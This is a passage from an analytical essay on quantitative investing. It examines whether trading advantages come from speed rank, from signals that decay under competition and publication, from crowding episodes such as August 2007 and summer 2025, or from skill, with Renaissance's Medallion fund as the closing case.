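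Baron and colleagues then tested whether revenue depended on a firm's speed in microseconds or on its speed rank. Firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 Swedish kronor a day in these stocks. Being among the five fastest added about 15,500, and being the fastest of all added another 24,600, so the fastest firm earned almost five times as much as the slower firms. Once the regression included rank, absolute speed no longer had a statistically significant effect. The fastest firms earned more in total because they reached more opportunities before anyone else did, though they did not earn reliably more per krona traded.

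Faster firms might do better because they are also better run, so the researchers looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange sold faster connections to firms that kept their computers in its building. Firms that moved up the speed ranking after an upgrade improved their results relative to firms that moved down. This suggests that speed caused the improvement, but the evidence is only three cases of firms moving up and four of firms moving down.

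The advantage also persisted. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was, on average, 0.63 standard deviations above it the next. Random monthly swings lower that number, so the underlying advantage was probably more persistent. New entrants tended to be slower, earn less and leave sooner.

Over the five years, the five fastest firms as a group cut their response times from above 1,280 microseconds to nearly the leader's speed. The concentration of revenue showed no significant trend, and the industry's total revenue did not fall. If absolute speed had been the source of profit, the leader's share should have shrunk as the others caught up.

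Speed wasn't the only way to make money. The average response time across all 16 firms stayed near 25 milliseconds because the slower ones did not speed up. Some of the slower firms may instead have used their computers to interpret information better.

### Having a tool and having the best one

The evidence calls for distinguishing absolute from relative advantages, which the historical pattern does not do. An absolute advantage, like the one Thorp had with his warrant formula, comes from having a tool that others lack, and it disappears when they buy the same tool. A relative advantage comes from having a better tool than anyone else, and it lasts as long as the firm stays ahead, even if every rival's tools improve each year.

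Suppose five equally fast firms split $100 million a year from trading against stale quotes, earning $20 million each. A faster link costs $15 million a year. If one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and makes $85 million after paying for the link. The others earn nothing unless they buy it too. When all five have the link, each collects $20 million again but keeps only $5 million after paying for it. No firm can gain by giving up its link, though all five would be better off if none had one. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma.

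In that example, the link suppliers end up with $75 million of the $100 million. Real suppliers include exchanges, which rent out space next to their machines and sell direct data feeds that deliver new quotes within tens of microseconds. Users of the shared public feed in the United States waited about 1,128 microseconds in 2015 and 2016, according to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), though that delay has since fallen. *Will the Market Fix the Market* argues that competition keeps exchanges' trading fees low but lets them profit from selling speed, which gives them a reason to resist auctions that would end the race.

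The trading firms seem to have kept more than the example implies. In the public filings that Baron and colleagues examined, trading profit was 27% to 65% of trading revenue, and technology and other fixed costs were a fairly small part of expenses. Firms that publish accounts may be more successful than most, but competing on speed clearly did not use up all of the profit.

The London count of winners is from 2015 and can't easily be updated with public data, so it is harder to tell how concentrated these profits are now. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined messages from CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and found many transactions within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the public feed omits the failed attempts that would confirm it. Speed still matters to trading firms. In a survey reported in Finance Magnates' *One in Five Quant Firms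 Lacks Backup Market Data as Volatility Surges*, about 62% of firms said they had to stay competitive on latency, including 24% that said they had to be at the front. For the rest of that 62%, speed is a cost of staying in business rather than a source of alpha.

### Whether the fast firms earned it

Defenders of high-frequency trading see its profits as a fair price for a better market. Human dealers used to charge more for the same service, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites research showing that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Speed also lets market makers cancel stale quotes before others trade on them, so they can offer narrower spreads. Baron and colleagues found that the five fastest firms earned more than slower ones when other traders accepted their offers. They estimated that high-frequency trading costs everyone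 else 0.1 to 0.4 basis points of the amount traded, a small fraction of the spread.

Aquilina and colleagues are much more critical, but their estimate is similar. They estimate that races cost other traders about 0.5 basis points, or $50 on a $1 million trade, and that ending them would cut the cost of trading by 17%. The two sides disagree mainly about what investors get for the money.

The defenders are right about the move from people to computers, but that doesn't justify the race for speed that followed. Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. In Sweden the cost to other traders rose slightly from 2010 to 2014, although ordinary competition among market makers should have lowered it. It is also hard to see what an investor gains when a price adjusts 10 microseconds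 sooner. In London the top six firms took about 80% of the volume traded in races and supplied 42% of it, so at least some of their income came from trading against outdated quotes rather than providing quotes.

A cost of half a basis point hardly matters to a household saving for retirement, but it matters more to a quantitative hedge fund that makes a small profit on each trade. The model described earlier has an expected gain of 2 basis points per trade, and paying the cost of other firms' races on both the purchase and the sale would take about half of it.

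## Why trading signals lose their returns

A trading signal forecasts a price move, and everyone who trades on it pushes the price part of the way to the predicted level, which leaves less profit for the next trader. The second premise of the argument from history, that alpha shrinks as tools spread, relies on this effect. The speed race was different because faster rivals did not shrink the total profit available.

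A trading signal's return can fall for four reasons, not all of which involve tools spreading. Rivals may discover the signal themselves, or academics may publish it. The fund that found it may grow until its own orders move prices against it, even if nobody else knows the signal. Or the researchers may have overfitted the signal to past data, so the return they measured was never real.

### What free entry does to alpha

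Suppose a signal earns 10% a year on the first dollar and one percentage point less for every billion dollars that traders put into it. All the money in the signal earns the same return, and running the strategy costs 2% of the money invested. With $K$ billion invested in total:

$$\text{net alpha} = (10 - K) - 2 = 8 - K \text{ percent}$$

If anyone can use the signal, investors keep adding money until net alpha falls to zero. This happens at $8 billion, where costs equal the signal's 2% return.

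A sole owner would stop investing at $4 billion. The signal then earns 6%, and the owner keeps 4%, or $160 million a year. A fifth billion would earn $30 million but lower the return on the other four by a percentage point, which costs $40 million. A fund with a good signal may therefore turn new clients away.

The cases in between depend on how many firms know the signal. The table assumes that each firm invests the amount that earns it the most profit, given what the others have invested.

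| Firms using the signal | Total invested | Net alpha | Yearly profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.0 billion | 4.0% | $160 million |
| 2 | $5.3 billion | 2.7% | $71 million |
| 5 | $6.7 billion | 1.3% | $18 million |
| 10 | $7.3 billion | 0.7% | $5 million |
| No limit | $8.0 billion | 0% | $0 |

If one departing employee took the signal to a rival, the owner would lose $89 million a year, so it makes sense for funds to be secretive. *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability*, from the newsletter Systematically Biased, points out that practitioners have little reason to reveal a strategy that isn't already widely known, especially if it has limited capacity. This secrecy also limits the evidence on decay, because nearly all of it comes from signals that someone chose to publish.

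A fund's own growth can use up its alpha, even without competitors. A manager who charges 1% of assets collects $40 million a year on $4 billion and $70 million on $7 billion, even though clients earn nothing after costs and fees at the larger size.

Now suppose a new tool cuts the running cost from 2% to 1% for everyone. Under free entry, investors add a ninth billion dollars, the signal's return falls to 1%, and net alpha is zero again. The tool has made prices more accurate without making its users richer. If only one firm has the tool, its rivals still need a return of 2% to break even, so they stop adding money once the return falls to 2%, and the firm earns 1% after costs on every dollar it invests. The fastest trading firms had this kind of relative advantage.

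The numbers are invented, and real returns don't fall in a straight line, but the result only requires that returns fall as money comes in and that newcomers can find the signal. It also implies that competition should push a signal's return down to the cost of trading on it, not to zero. Researchers can therefore check whether more of the return survives in stocks that are expensive to trade.

### Separating overfitting from competition

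Academic journals provide a natural test because the date each published signal became public is known. McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016) rebuilt 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies, including momentum, ratios of accounting value to market price, and changes in analysts' recommendations. For most predictors, the test portfolio bought the fifth of stocks with the highest expected returns based on the original study and shorted the fifth with the lowest.

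They then compared three periods. The average predictor earned 0.582% a month during the years the original study covered, 0.402% between the end of those years and publication (56 months on average), and 0.264% after publication. A regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record estimates that returns were 26% lower before publication and 58% lower after it.

Returns between the end of a study's data and its publication help distinguish the effect of overfitting from that of trading by readers. An overfitted predictor should stop earning returns as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read the study. Any further drop after publication should therefore come from trading. On this reasoning, overfitting accounts for at most 26 percentage points of the decline, and trading for at least the other 32. The overfitting figure is a maximum because some investors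 see drafts early and could have traded on them, and trading volume in the relevant stocks did rise before publication.

The split is imprecise because the standard error on the decline before publication is about half the size of the estimate. The true decline could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 50%. The extra drop after publication is statistically significant, though, and other evidence suggests that traders caused it. Short sellers bet more heavily against the stocks that each predictor rated worst, and by McLean and Pontiff's measure this extra shorting roughly tripled after publication. Returns fell less for predictors whose stocks were costly or risky to trade, as the entry model predicts.

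Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have lowered every signal's return at once and made publication appear to be the cause. But the decline after publication was still 53% when each signal was measured against the average of all signals in the same month.

### Whether the signals were ever real

Other economists doubt that there was much to compete away. Hou, Xue and Zhang retested 452 published anomalies, patterns in returns that standard theory doesn't explain, and 65% failed the usual test of statistical significance, according to Systematically Biased's *Pockets of Replicability*. Many of the original studies had given microcaps, the tiny companies that make up about 61% of US stocks but only 3% of the market's value, as much weight as large companies. Hou, Xue and Zhang reduced their influence. In *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns*, Linnainmaa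 and Roberts (2017) also found that few anomalies persist outside the original data, and they question how much investors learn from academic research.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with 153 factors in 93 countries. They started from the 35% of anomalies that passed Hou and colleagues' test and showed which choices raise or lower the figure:

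- With a longer sample, 15 added factors and different rules for building portfolios, 55.6% of US factors passed.
- Leaving out factors that the original studies had never found significant raised this to 61.3%.
- Testing alpha, with the effect of the market removed, instead of the raw return raised it to 82.4%.
- A standard correction for having tested many factors lowered it to 75.6%.
- A Bayesian model, which starts by assuming that every alpha is zero and then lets similar factors inform one another, brought it back to 82.4%.

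The change from raw returns to alpha makes the largest difference after the first step. It is easy to defend because a portfolio that is long safe stocks and short risky ones loses money when the market rises, which can hide a real alpha. The first step is harder to judge because it combines many small choices. Kelly and Pedersen both work at AQR, which sells funds built on factors like these, but the researchers have published their data and code so others can check the result.

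Their findings still support decay. The average alpha in their data fell 47%, from 0.49% a month in the original samples to 0.26% afterwards, so even a real factor can lose about half its return.

Jensen and colleagues also looked at the years before each original sample began, when no one could have been trading on the study. Across factors, an extra percentage point of alpha in the original sample was associated with an extra 0.57 points in the earlier years but only 0.26 points in the later ones. They calculate that the figure would be about 0.9 with no overfitting and no competition. Overfitting therefore seems to explain the shortfall in the earlier years, while trading seems to add to it in the later ones. This division is rough, because the two comparisons cover somewhat different factors and markets changed over time, but it is consistent with McLean and Pontiff's conclusion that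 both causes matter.

A study of global stock markets cited by Jensen and colleagues fits less well, because it found that signals' returns reliably declined after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere can read the same journals, but perhaps US stocks are cheaper to trade and attract more hedge funds. If so, publishing a signal destroys its return only where enough money is available to trade on it.

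### What published signals earn now

Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, split the record of about 200 published anomalies by date and by company size. The figures are the median anomaly's monthly return before trading costs, in basis points:

| | Through 2005 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All stocks | 48 | 19 |
| Without the smallest companies | 26 | 7 |

Seven basis points a month is less than 1% a year, and the median Sharpe ratio was 0.11. Chen and Welch also checked whether luck could explain the better anomalies' returns. If all the anomalies were worthless, their t-statistics would scatter around zero with a variance of about 1, and the actual variance was 1.09. After an adjustment for luck, the return of the best surviving anomaly falls from 66 basis points a month to 6.

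This is compatible with the 82.4% replication rate because the two studies test different things. Jensen and colleagues test whether a factor had alpha over its whole history, including decades when few people could trade on it. Chen and Welch look only at whether a manager of large portfolios could have used it in the last 20 years. They accept that most of the anomalies were real and conclude that investors' trading eliminated them.

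According to Chen and Welch, anomaly portfolios replace about 40% of their holdings each month and lean toward stocks with wide bid-ask spreads, which makes them expensive to trade. At 25 basis points per trade, this turnover costs about 20 basis points a month, roughly what the median anomaly earned across all stocks after 2005. They cite Chen and Velikov, who calculated that the average anomaly returned about −1 basis point a month after costs in those years, or about 4 with the most careful trading. Both figures are very close to the zero that the entry model predicts, so the second premise holds up well for published signals. Chen and Welch do not test private data or machine learning models that combine many signals.

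### Data that only some can afford

Satellite images of car parks show how a signal decays when it is legal to buy but expensive. Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over stores and count cars, and in 2011 RS Metrics began selling daily counts extracted from satellite images. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, studied RS Metrics' data on 67,078 stores of 44 large US retailers through 2017.

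For each retailer they calculated the share of parking spaces in use over a quarter and compared it with the figure for the same stores a year earlier. Fuller car parks predicted better results. Over the three days around the earnings announcement, retailers with an unusual increase in parking beat the market by 1.6%, and those with an unusual decrease trailed it by nearly 3%. Most of the gain came on the announcement itself, so prices had not yet reflected what buyers of the data knew. Individual investors were net buyers of shares in retailers about to report bad news.

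The data cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and processing them cost more. A rival vendor, Orbital Insight, started selling similar data in mid-2015. Katona and colleagues found no detectable increase, on average over the whole period, in how quickly prices reflected the retailers' results, but the speed did improve gradually as more investors adopted such data.

A fixed cost of this kind explains why the return can last for years. If each firm in the entry model must also spend $5 million a year to use the signal, the tenth firm to enter earns $5.3 million before that cost, but an eleventh would earn only $4.4 million and stays out. The ten firms then share a net alpha of 0.7% before the fixed cost. If a cheaper tool cuts the fixed cost to $500,000, 34 firms can cover it, and the alpha falls to about 0.2%. Making a signal easier to use can reduce its return more than publishing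 the idea behind it, because an idea like counting cars is easy to think of.

Buying more data can restore some of the advantage. Investors who combined both vendors' counts could trade more profitably than those who had only one. But a signal about 44 retailers allows at most 176 bets a year, so it can support only a small part of a large fund.

### Leverage in place of alpha

Daily prices show the same decline in one of the simplest strategies in statistical arbitrage. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a rule that researchers had published in 1990. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better. The position in stock $i$, out of $N$ stocks, is

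$$\omega_{i,t} = -\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1} - R_{m,t-1}\right)$$

where $R_{i,t-1}$ is the stock's return on the previous day and $R_{m,t-1}$ is the average return of all the stocks. A stock that beat the average by 2% gets a short position twice as large as one that beat it by 1%.

Before costs, the rule earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. The decline matters more than the level, because nobody could have collected the 1995 return. Doing so required trading 4,781 stocks every day, and most of the return came from small companies. The smallest tenth of stocks earned 3.57% a day, while the largest tenth earned 0.04%. As the rule's returns fell, the money in the kinds of hedge fund most likely to use such strategies grew to more than $160 billion.

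Competition was probably not the only cause. Khandani and Lo also mention calmer markets, fewer orders from individuals, and the switch from fractions of a dollar to cents in quoted prices. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) argues that falling returns alone cannot identify crowding, because chance and changes in risk premiums, costs or the sample can produce the same decline.

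Clients still expected the old returns, and funds could deliver them only by borrowing. With $100 million of capital, a fund that holds $100 million of long positions and $100 million of short ones has leverage of 2 to 1. At that level, the rule earned 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.15% in 2006. To match the 1998 return, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 8 to 1 in 2006 and almost 9 to 1 in 2007. The researchers calculated these ratios and could not see how much funds actually borrowed.

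### August 2007

Leverage made crowding dangerous. Crowding means that many investors hold similar positions because they use similar signals, and it can cause losses even when every signal still works. In the week of August 6, 2007, several of the most consistent quantitative funds suddenly lost large sums while other hedge funds did not. The press reported losses for the month of 5% to 30%. Khandani and Lo's simulation reproduces the pattern:

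| Date | Contrarian rule, 2 to 1 | Contrarian rule, 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a market decline cannot have caused the early losses. Over three days, the unleveraged rule lost 7.6 times a normal move, based on its 2006 volatility. With 8 to 1 leverage, it lost about a quarter of its capital. It recovered most of the loss on Friday.

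Khandani and Lo propose that one or more large funds or bank trading desks sold a quantitative stock portfolio quickly, probably to raise cash after losses on mortgages and other credit. This meant selling stocks that similar models ranked highly and buying back those they ranked poorly. These trades moved prices against every fund with the same positions. Those funds, or their lenders, then cut positions to limit risk, and their trades caused the next day's losses. Once the selling stopped, prices returned to roughly where they had been.

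The reversal is the best evidence for this account. If the signals had stopped working, there would have been no reason for prices to recover on Friday. The reversal also meant that funds lost more if they took the ordinary precaution of cutting their positions. At 8-to-1 leverage, a fund that kept all its positions lost about 4% of its starting capital over the four days, while one that sold half of them on Wednesday night lost about 10%.

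The researchers had no access to any fund's holdings and called their hypotheses tentative. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data to date the selling more precisely. Their simulations point to a short burst of selling on the morning of August 1 and a longer one on August 6, from the market's open until 1 p.m., before the large losses began. The simulations also suggest that market makers temporarily withdrew capital starting on August 8, when funds most needed someone to trade with.

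A comparison with 1998 supports the role of crowding. That August, Russia defaulted on its bonds and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to collapse, yet the contrarian rule showed no sign of trouble. By 2007 there was more money in such strategies, probably more leverage, and more firms that ran both credit and stock portfolios, so losses in one could force sales in the other. Over a longer period, McLean and Pontiff found that a predictor's returns moved with those of other unpublished predictors until it was published, and then with those of published ones, as if the same investors were now trading all the published predictors.

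The evidence doesn't show that crowding causes every crash in a popular strategy. A study of institutional holdings of momentum stocks by Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke, cited in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, did not support crowding as a general explanation for momentum's worst losses.

### When the competition leaves

If crowding lowers a strategy's returns, those returns should recover when money leaves, and pairs trading gives some support for this. In *Does Simple Pairs Trading Still Work?*, Do and Faff (2010) confirmed that its profits had kept falling since the earlier study by Gatev and colleagues. But they found that it did well in long periods of turbulence, including the 2008 financial crisis. Funds short of cash had to close positions in those periods, which widened the price gaps between paired stocks and left fewer traders to close them. Higher volatility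 also produces more gaps, though, so less competition may not fully explain the recovery.

Trading costs again take most of the remaining return. LeCompte's *Pairs Trading Net Profitability* reports Do and Faff's later estimate that pairs trading earned 0.12% a month after trading costs from 1962 to 2009, and that the best versions, which paired stocks within an industry, earned 0.29%. The 0.12% figure is about 1.4% a year, and the average includes the profitable early decades.

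### The summer of 2025

Funds now watch for crowding, but it has not gone away. From June to late July 2025, quantitative stock funds lost an estimated 4.2% while US stocks rose about 8%, according to Goldman Sachs figures in MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025). The losses came in small daily amounts rather than a few large ones. Over the same weeks, heavily shorted stocks rallied and shares of profitable companies lagged, the reverse of what many quantitative funds bet on.

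MSCI, which sells risk models and crowding indicators to investors, found that stocks that were both heavily shorted and volatile rose more than the two effects would explain separately. Stocks at the extremes of several factors also moved together less closely than before, which suggests that funds were closing similar positions. MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings, so it calls this explanation only plausible. A rally in weak companies would have hurt these funds even if they had held different positions from one another, so crowding may have increased the losses without starting them.

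The losses were modest. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reported that the flagship fund of Qube Research & Technologies lost 4.5% in July but was up more than 13% for the year. Quantitative stock funds lost about 2% on average in July. Hedgeweek's *Stock-pickers outperform in July as quants stumble and multi-strats hold steady* reported that human stock-pickers gained nearly 1.5% that month, largely because they owned popular large companies whose shares kept rising.

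A year later, in July 2026, Mackenzie and Cooper reported in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* that systematic funds' gains for the year had fallen from 14.4% to 10.8% in just over two weeks, as volatile technology shares moved against crowded trades. This time stock-picking funds also lost money, falling 2.2% over the same period.

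## Whether lasting returns come from skill or from the tools

Most signals lose their returns as more investors trade on them, yet a few firms have earned high returns for decades. The third premise of the argument from history is that these firms lasted because they used their tools skillfully. In the strong version of this premise, a tool never yields lasting alpha because rivals catch up, so any alpha that remains must come from the people using the tool. In the weak version, a tool can yield alpha for a long time, but only alongside complementary assets such as private data, low trading costs or trained staff.

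The speed race is a counterexample to the strong version, since buying a faster connection seems to have been profitable for as long as rivals had nothing faster. The weak version is harder to refute, and it draws on older research into ordinary companies.

### Scarcity and complementary assets

By the end of the 1990s, information technology took up nearly half of American companies' capital spending, compared with less than 5% in 1965. Carr (2003), in *IT doesn't matter, part 1*, argued that a resource gives a company an advantage over competitors only if it is scarce, though many executives assumed that importance was enough. Railroads and electric power gave early users an advantage while the networks were being built, then became inputs that every competitor bought. Carr expected the same to happen with data storage, processing and transmission.

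Many of a hedge fund's tools fit this description, since anyone can rent computers and download standard machine learning software. Data connections are a partial exception, because only one firm can have the fastest.

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, the economist David Teece asked who profits from an invention. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, which images cross-sections of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost the lead to later entrants within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Teece argues that an invention almost always needs other assets, such as manufacturing and after-sales support. When rivals can easily copy the invention, profits depend on who has access to those assets.

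He calls an asset generic if it serves many purposes, specialized if either it or the invention depends on the other but not both, and cospecialized if each depends on the other. In a fund, rented computers are generic. A team of researchers and the code they have written over ten years are cospecialized, because the code is hard to maintain without the team and the team is less productive without the code. A rival can quickly rent the same computers, but it would have to hire most of the team to get the rest.

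But Teece's theory does not support the strong version. If patents or secrecy keep imitators out, an inventor has time to acquire whatever else it needs. Most companies struggle to keep secrets because they have to sell products that competitors can take apart. A hedge fund never has to sell its model, so secrecy can protect a trading tool unusually well. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a fund's returns come from its tools or from skill.

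### Where the reward for skill goes

A fund's clients may see none of the benefit of its skill. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, start from the fact that investors pour money into funds that have done well, even though past winners rarely keep winning. In their model, investors learn about a manager's ability from past returns and add money until they expect to do no better than an index fund:

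$$\varphi - \frac{C(q)}{q} - f = 0$$

Here $\varphi$ is the return above the index that investors expect the manager to earn before costs, $q$ is the size of the fund, $C(q)$ is the cost of trading and research, and $f$ is the fee. Costs grow faster than the fund because larger orders move prices further.

Suppose manager A has a $\varphi$ of 10%, and each billion dollars under active management adds one percentage point to the cost per dollar. A makes the most by managing $5 billion actively, which earns $500 million above the index and costs $250 million. With a fee of 1.5%, clients keep adding money until the fees equal the $250 million left after costs, which happens when the fund reaches $16.7 billion. A puts the extra $11.7 billion in the index. Manager B has a $\varphi$ of 5% and, by the same calculation, makes $62.5 million. A's $\varphi$ is twice B's and A makes four times as much,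 but both managers' clients get exactly the index return.

Clients' net alpha is therefore a poor measure of managers' skill. Berk and Green fitted their model to how often US mutual funds closed and how strongly money followed returns. In the fitted model, about 80% of managers could beat a 1.5% fee on the first dollar they managed. That estimate depends on investors being rational. Money would also follow returns if investors were chasing lucky funds, and the estimate would then be unreliable. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model also mishandles cases where investment gains and losses push a fund away from its best size. He proposes an alternative in which investors still learn whether managers have skill.

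If the basic idea is right, lasting skill should appear in managers' incomes. It should appear in a fund's returns only if the fund turns away investors' money. The best-known fund that does so belongs almost entirely to the people who run it.

### Medallion

Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded Renaissance Technologies in 1982, and the firm started its Medallion fund in 1988. Gregory Zuckerman published the fund's annual returns in a 2019 book, and the finance professor Bradford Cornell then analyzed them. *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that, before fees, Medallion averaged 66% a year from 1988 through 2018 and never had a losing year. After fees, it returned 39% a year.

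Cornell calculated that $100 would have grown to $399 million at the returns before fees, compared with $1,910 in the US stock market. Even an investor who switched between stocks and Treasury bills each month, knowing in advance which would do better, would have ended with $331,288.

Nobody could have compounded a large sum at the rate that produced the $399 million, because $10 million would have become about $40 trillion. Simons said in 2019 that the firm realized after about 15 years that a larger fund would move prices too much. The firm closed Medallion to new outside money in 1993 and removed the last outside investors in 2005. It pays out profits to keep the fund at about $10 billion.

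Medallion charges 5% of assets and 44% of profits, compared with the usual 2% and 20%. In a year with a 66% gain, those fees would leave about 34%, so the average return of 39% after fees implies that fees used to be lower. The return before fees is the better measure of the fund's performance, because since 2005 the fees have mostly moved money among insiders.

Sources disagree about Medallion's returns. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives a return of 25% after fees for 2016, but the figures Whyte reports are above 29% for every year from 2010 through 2018. Even so, luck is not a serious explanation for the fund's record. A fund with a 75% chance of making money each year would have about one chance in 7,500 of going 31 years without a loss, and most such funds would not have earned close to 66% a year.

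Outsiders know about Medallion's methods largely from Zuckerman and former employees. The fund holds thousands of short-term positions, both long and short. Robert Mercer, who used to help run the firm, reportedly told a friend that its trades were right 50.75% of the time. As at Thorp's firm, having computers was not enough. The fund began by following trends in commodity markets and was losing money after six months, so the firm overhauled its methods. Bloomberg's *Simons Makes Billions While Renaissance Investors Fume at Losses* (2021) describes a few years of trial and error before the researchers settled on trades lasting from seconds to a few months.

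Renaissance employs about 100 people with PhDs, mostly from outside finance. According to Harvard's *Renaissance Technologies*, Simons valued scientists less for their mathematics than for their reluctance to accept a winning strategy that might be a statistical fluke. That reluctance is plausibly a skill, because computers easily produce worthless backtests.

Experts disagree about what the record proves. The economist Kenneth French told Whyte that the people at Renaissance seem to be "just better than the rest of us." A hedge fund consultant called Medallion a technology business, in which spending more on researchers, computers and data buys a bigger edge. Cornell found no convincing explanation. *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend* (Calvello, 2020) counters that Cornell's puzzlement rests on a belief that investing is essentially a human activity.

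### The same firm's other funds

Renaissance also runs funds for outside clients, and the results of these funds are the hardest evidence to reconcile with a simple explanation based on skill. The Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) opened in 2005 and mostly bets that shares will rise. The Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha fund (RIDA) followed in 2012.

| Year | Medallion | RIEF | RIDA |
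|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | +82% | −16% | not yet open |
| 2009 | +41% | −6% | not yet open |
| 2016 | +25% | +21.5% | +10.7% |
| 2020 | +76% | −19% | −32% |

The 2009 figure for Medallion comes from Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund rises 41% in 2009, RIEF falls* (2010), and the 2020 figure comes from a single investor quoted in its *Renaissance's Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020* (2021). The investor did not say whether the 2020 figure was before or after fees, but the gap between Medallion and the public funds that year was too wide for fees to matter. When the public funds were losing money that spring, Cornell asked in Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*, "how could the public funds be down so much?"

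Renaissance partly explained RIEF's 2020 losses in letters to clients, described in Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm's Rotten Run of Results*. The models that set the fund's market exposure kept it too high during the March crash, then overcorrected and kept it too low during the recovery. RIEF lost 14% in the first quarter, less than the S&P 500's loss of almost 20%. From April through December, the index gained 47%, while RIEF's figures imply a further loss of about 6%.

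A later letter said that even good investments sometimes perform horribly, and that such poor results were not shocking in a long record. Both explanations can be true, but the account of overcorrection suggests a fault in the models as well as bad luck. Clients withdrew at least $5 billion in about two months.

One year is a small sample, and RIEF beat the S&P 500 in nine of its first 16 years. Through 2020 it returned 9.1% a year, according to Bloomberg, against 9.7% for the index. Berk and Green's model predicts returns close to the index for a skilled manager who accepts clients' money freely, but a manager with no skill could also have produced them.

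The outside funds have had better years since. RIEF was up 12.3% and RIDA 22.4% for 2026 through October (Hedgeweek, *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*). RIEF's returns were much more erratic a year earlier, when a 12.65% gain in November alone brought the fund to just 2.34% for the year (Taub, 2025, *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*).

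### What separates the funds

The Medallion investor told Institutional Investor that the firm's funds share only software and senior managers. If so, neither the software nor the managers' general ability can by itself explain the gap in their returns. The investor may be exaggerating. Renaissance may also give Medallion its best ideas, and it has a reason to, because insiders own the fund and, by Bloomberg's calculations, all of Simons's 2020 earnings came from it.

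Holding period probably explains more. RIEF holds positions for six months to a year, so it gets far fewer chances to be right. Suppose both kinds of fund forecast 3,000 stocks with Mercer's 50.75% accuracy, which gives a skill of 0.015 in Grinold's rule if wins and losses are equal in size:

| Average holding period | Bets a year | Information ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6,000 | 1.2 |
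| Two trading days | 375,000 | 9.2 |

Both ratios are too high, because real bets overlap and costs take a larger share of the gains from short-term trades. But the faster fund would still have a large advantage, even if its forecasts were no better. It can also find out sooner when a model has stopped working, which seems to have mattered in 2020. The Medallion investor said the fund had huge swings in March and then adapted to the recovery.

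Limited capacity explains why Renaissance doesn't run all its money the way it runs Medallion. A 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year. If the strategy could earn no more than that at any size, adding the $30 billion that RIEF managed in 2020 would cut the return to 16.5%. But limited capacity cannot explain why RIEF lost money that year while the index gained about 18%, because even a large fund with no edge could have bought the index.

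Leverage widened the gap but did not create it, because borrowing enlarges gains and losses without turning a loss into a gain. Zuckerman told Whyte that ample, cheap leverage was an overlooked part of Medallion's success and that the fund gets it because its returns are so consistent. Lenders' confidence is therefore a complementary asset that a new fund with the same models would lack.

Secrecy may explain why Medallion's signals have lasted, but not the difference between Renaissance's funds, since it covers all of them. The finance professor Campbell Harvey told Whyte that ideas usually spread when people change firms, and that Renaissance's staff have good reason to stay. He also credited low trading costs and the refusal to take on too much money. Harvey expected other firms to work out the algorithms eventually. If he is right, part of what now looks like skill is a tool that rivals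 have not yet copied.

### Skill inferred from success

French's remark illustrates a problem with the third premise. The main evidence that Renaissance's staff are better than everyone else is Medallion's return, but their skill is supposed to explain that return. No result could disprove this reasoning, because it implies that a firm that keeps earning alpha must be skilled and a firm that stops must not have been skilled enough.

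Berk and Green's model also does not separate skill from tools. They define skill as the part of a manager's return that investors expect to continue, and state that they do not model where it comes from. The model would therefore treat a brilliant researcher the same as a dull one with a secret dataset.

Survivorship bias makes the reasoning more misleading, because unlucky funds close and the managers of lucky ones credit their methods. Luck of that kind cannot explain Medallion's returns, but the same bias affects the lessons people draw from them. Other firms, though nobody has counted how many, have hired scientists and guarded their code without matching Medallion, so those habits are not enough to produce its returns.

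To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would need to measure skill without using returns, preferably before the returns are earned. Baron and colleagues did this for speed by measuring response times separately from revenue. Researchers could measure skill by tracking the share of a firm's new signals that still work in live trading, or by counting specialist staff, as some research on generative AI does. Renaissance publishes nothing that would allow such a test.

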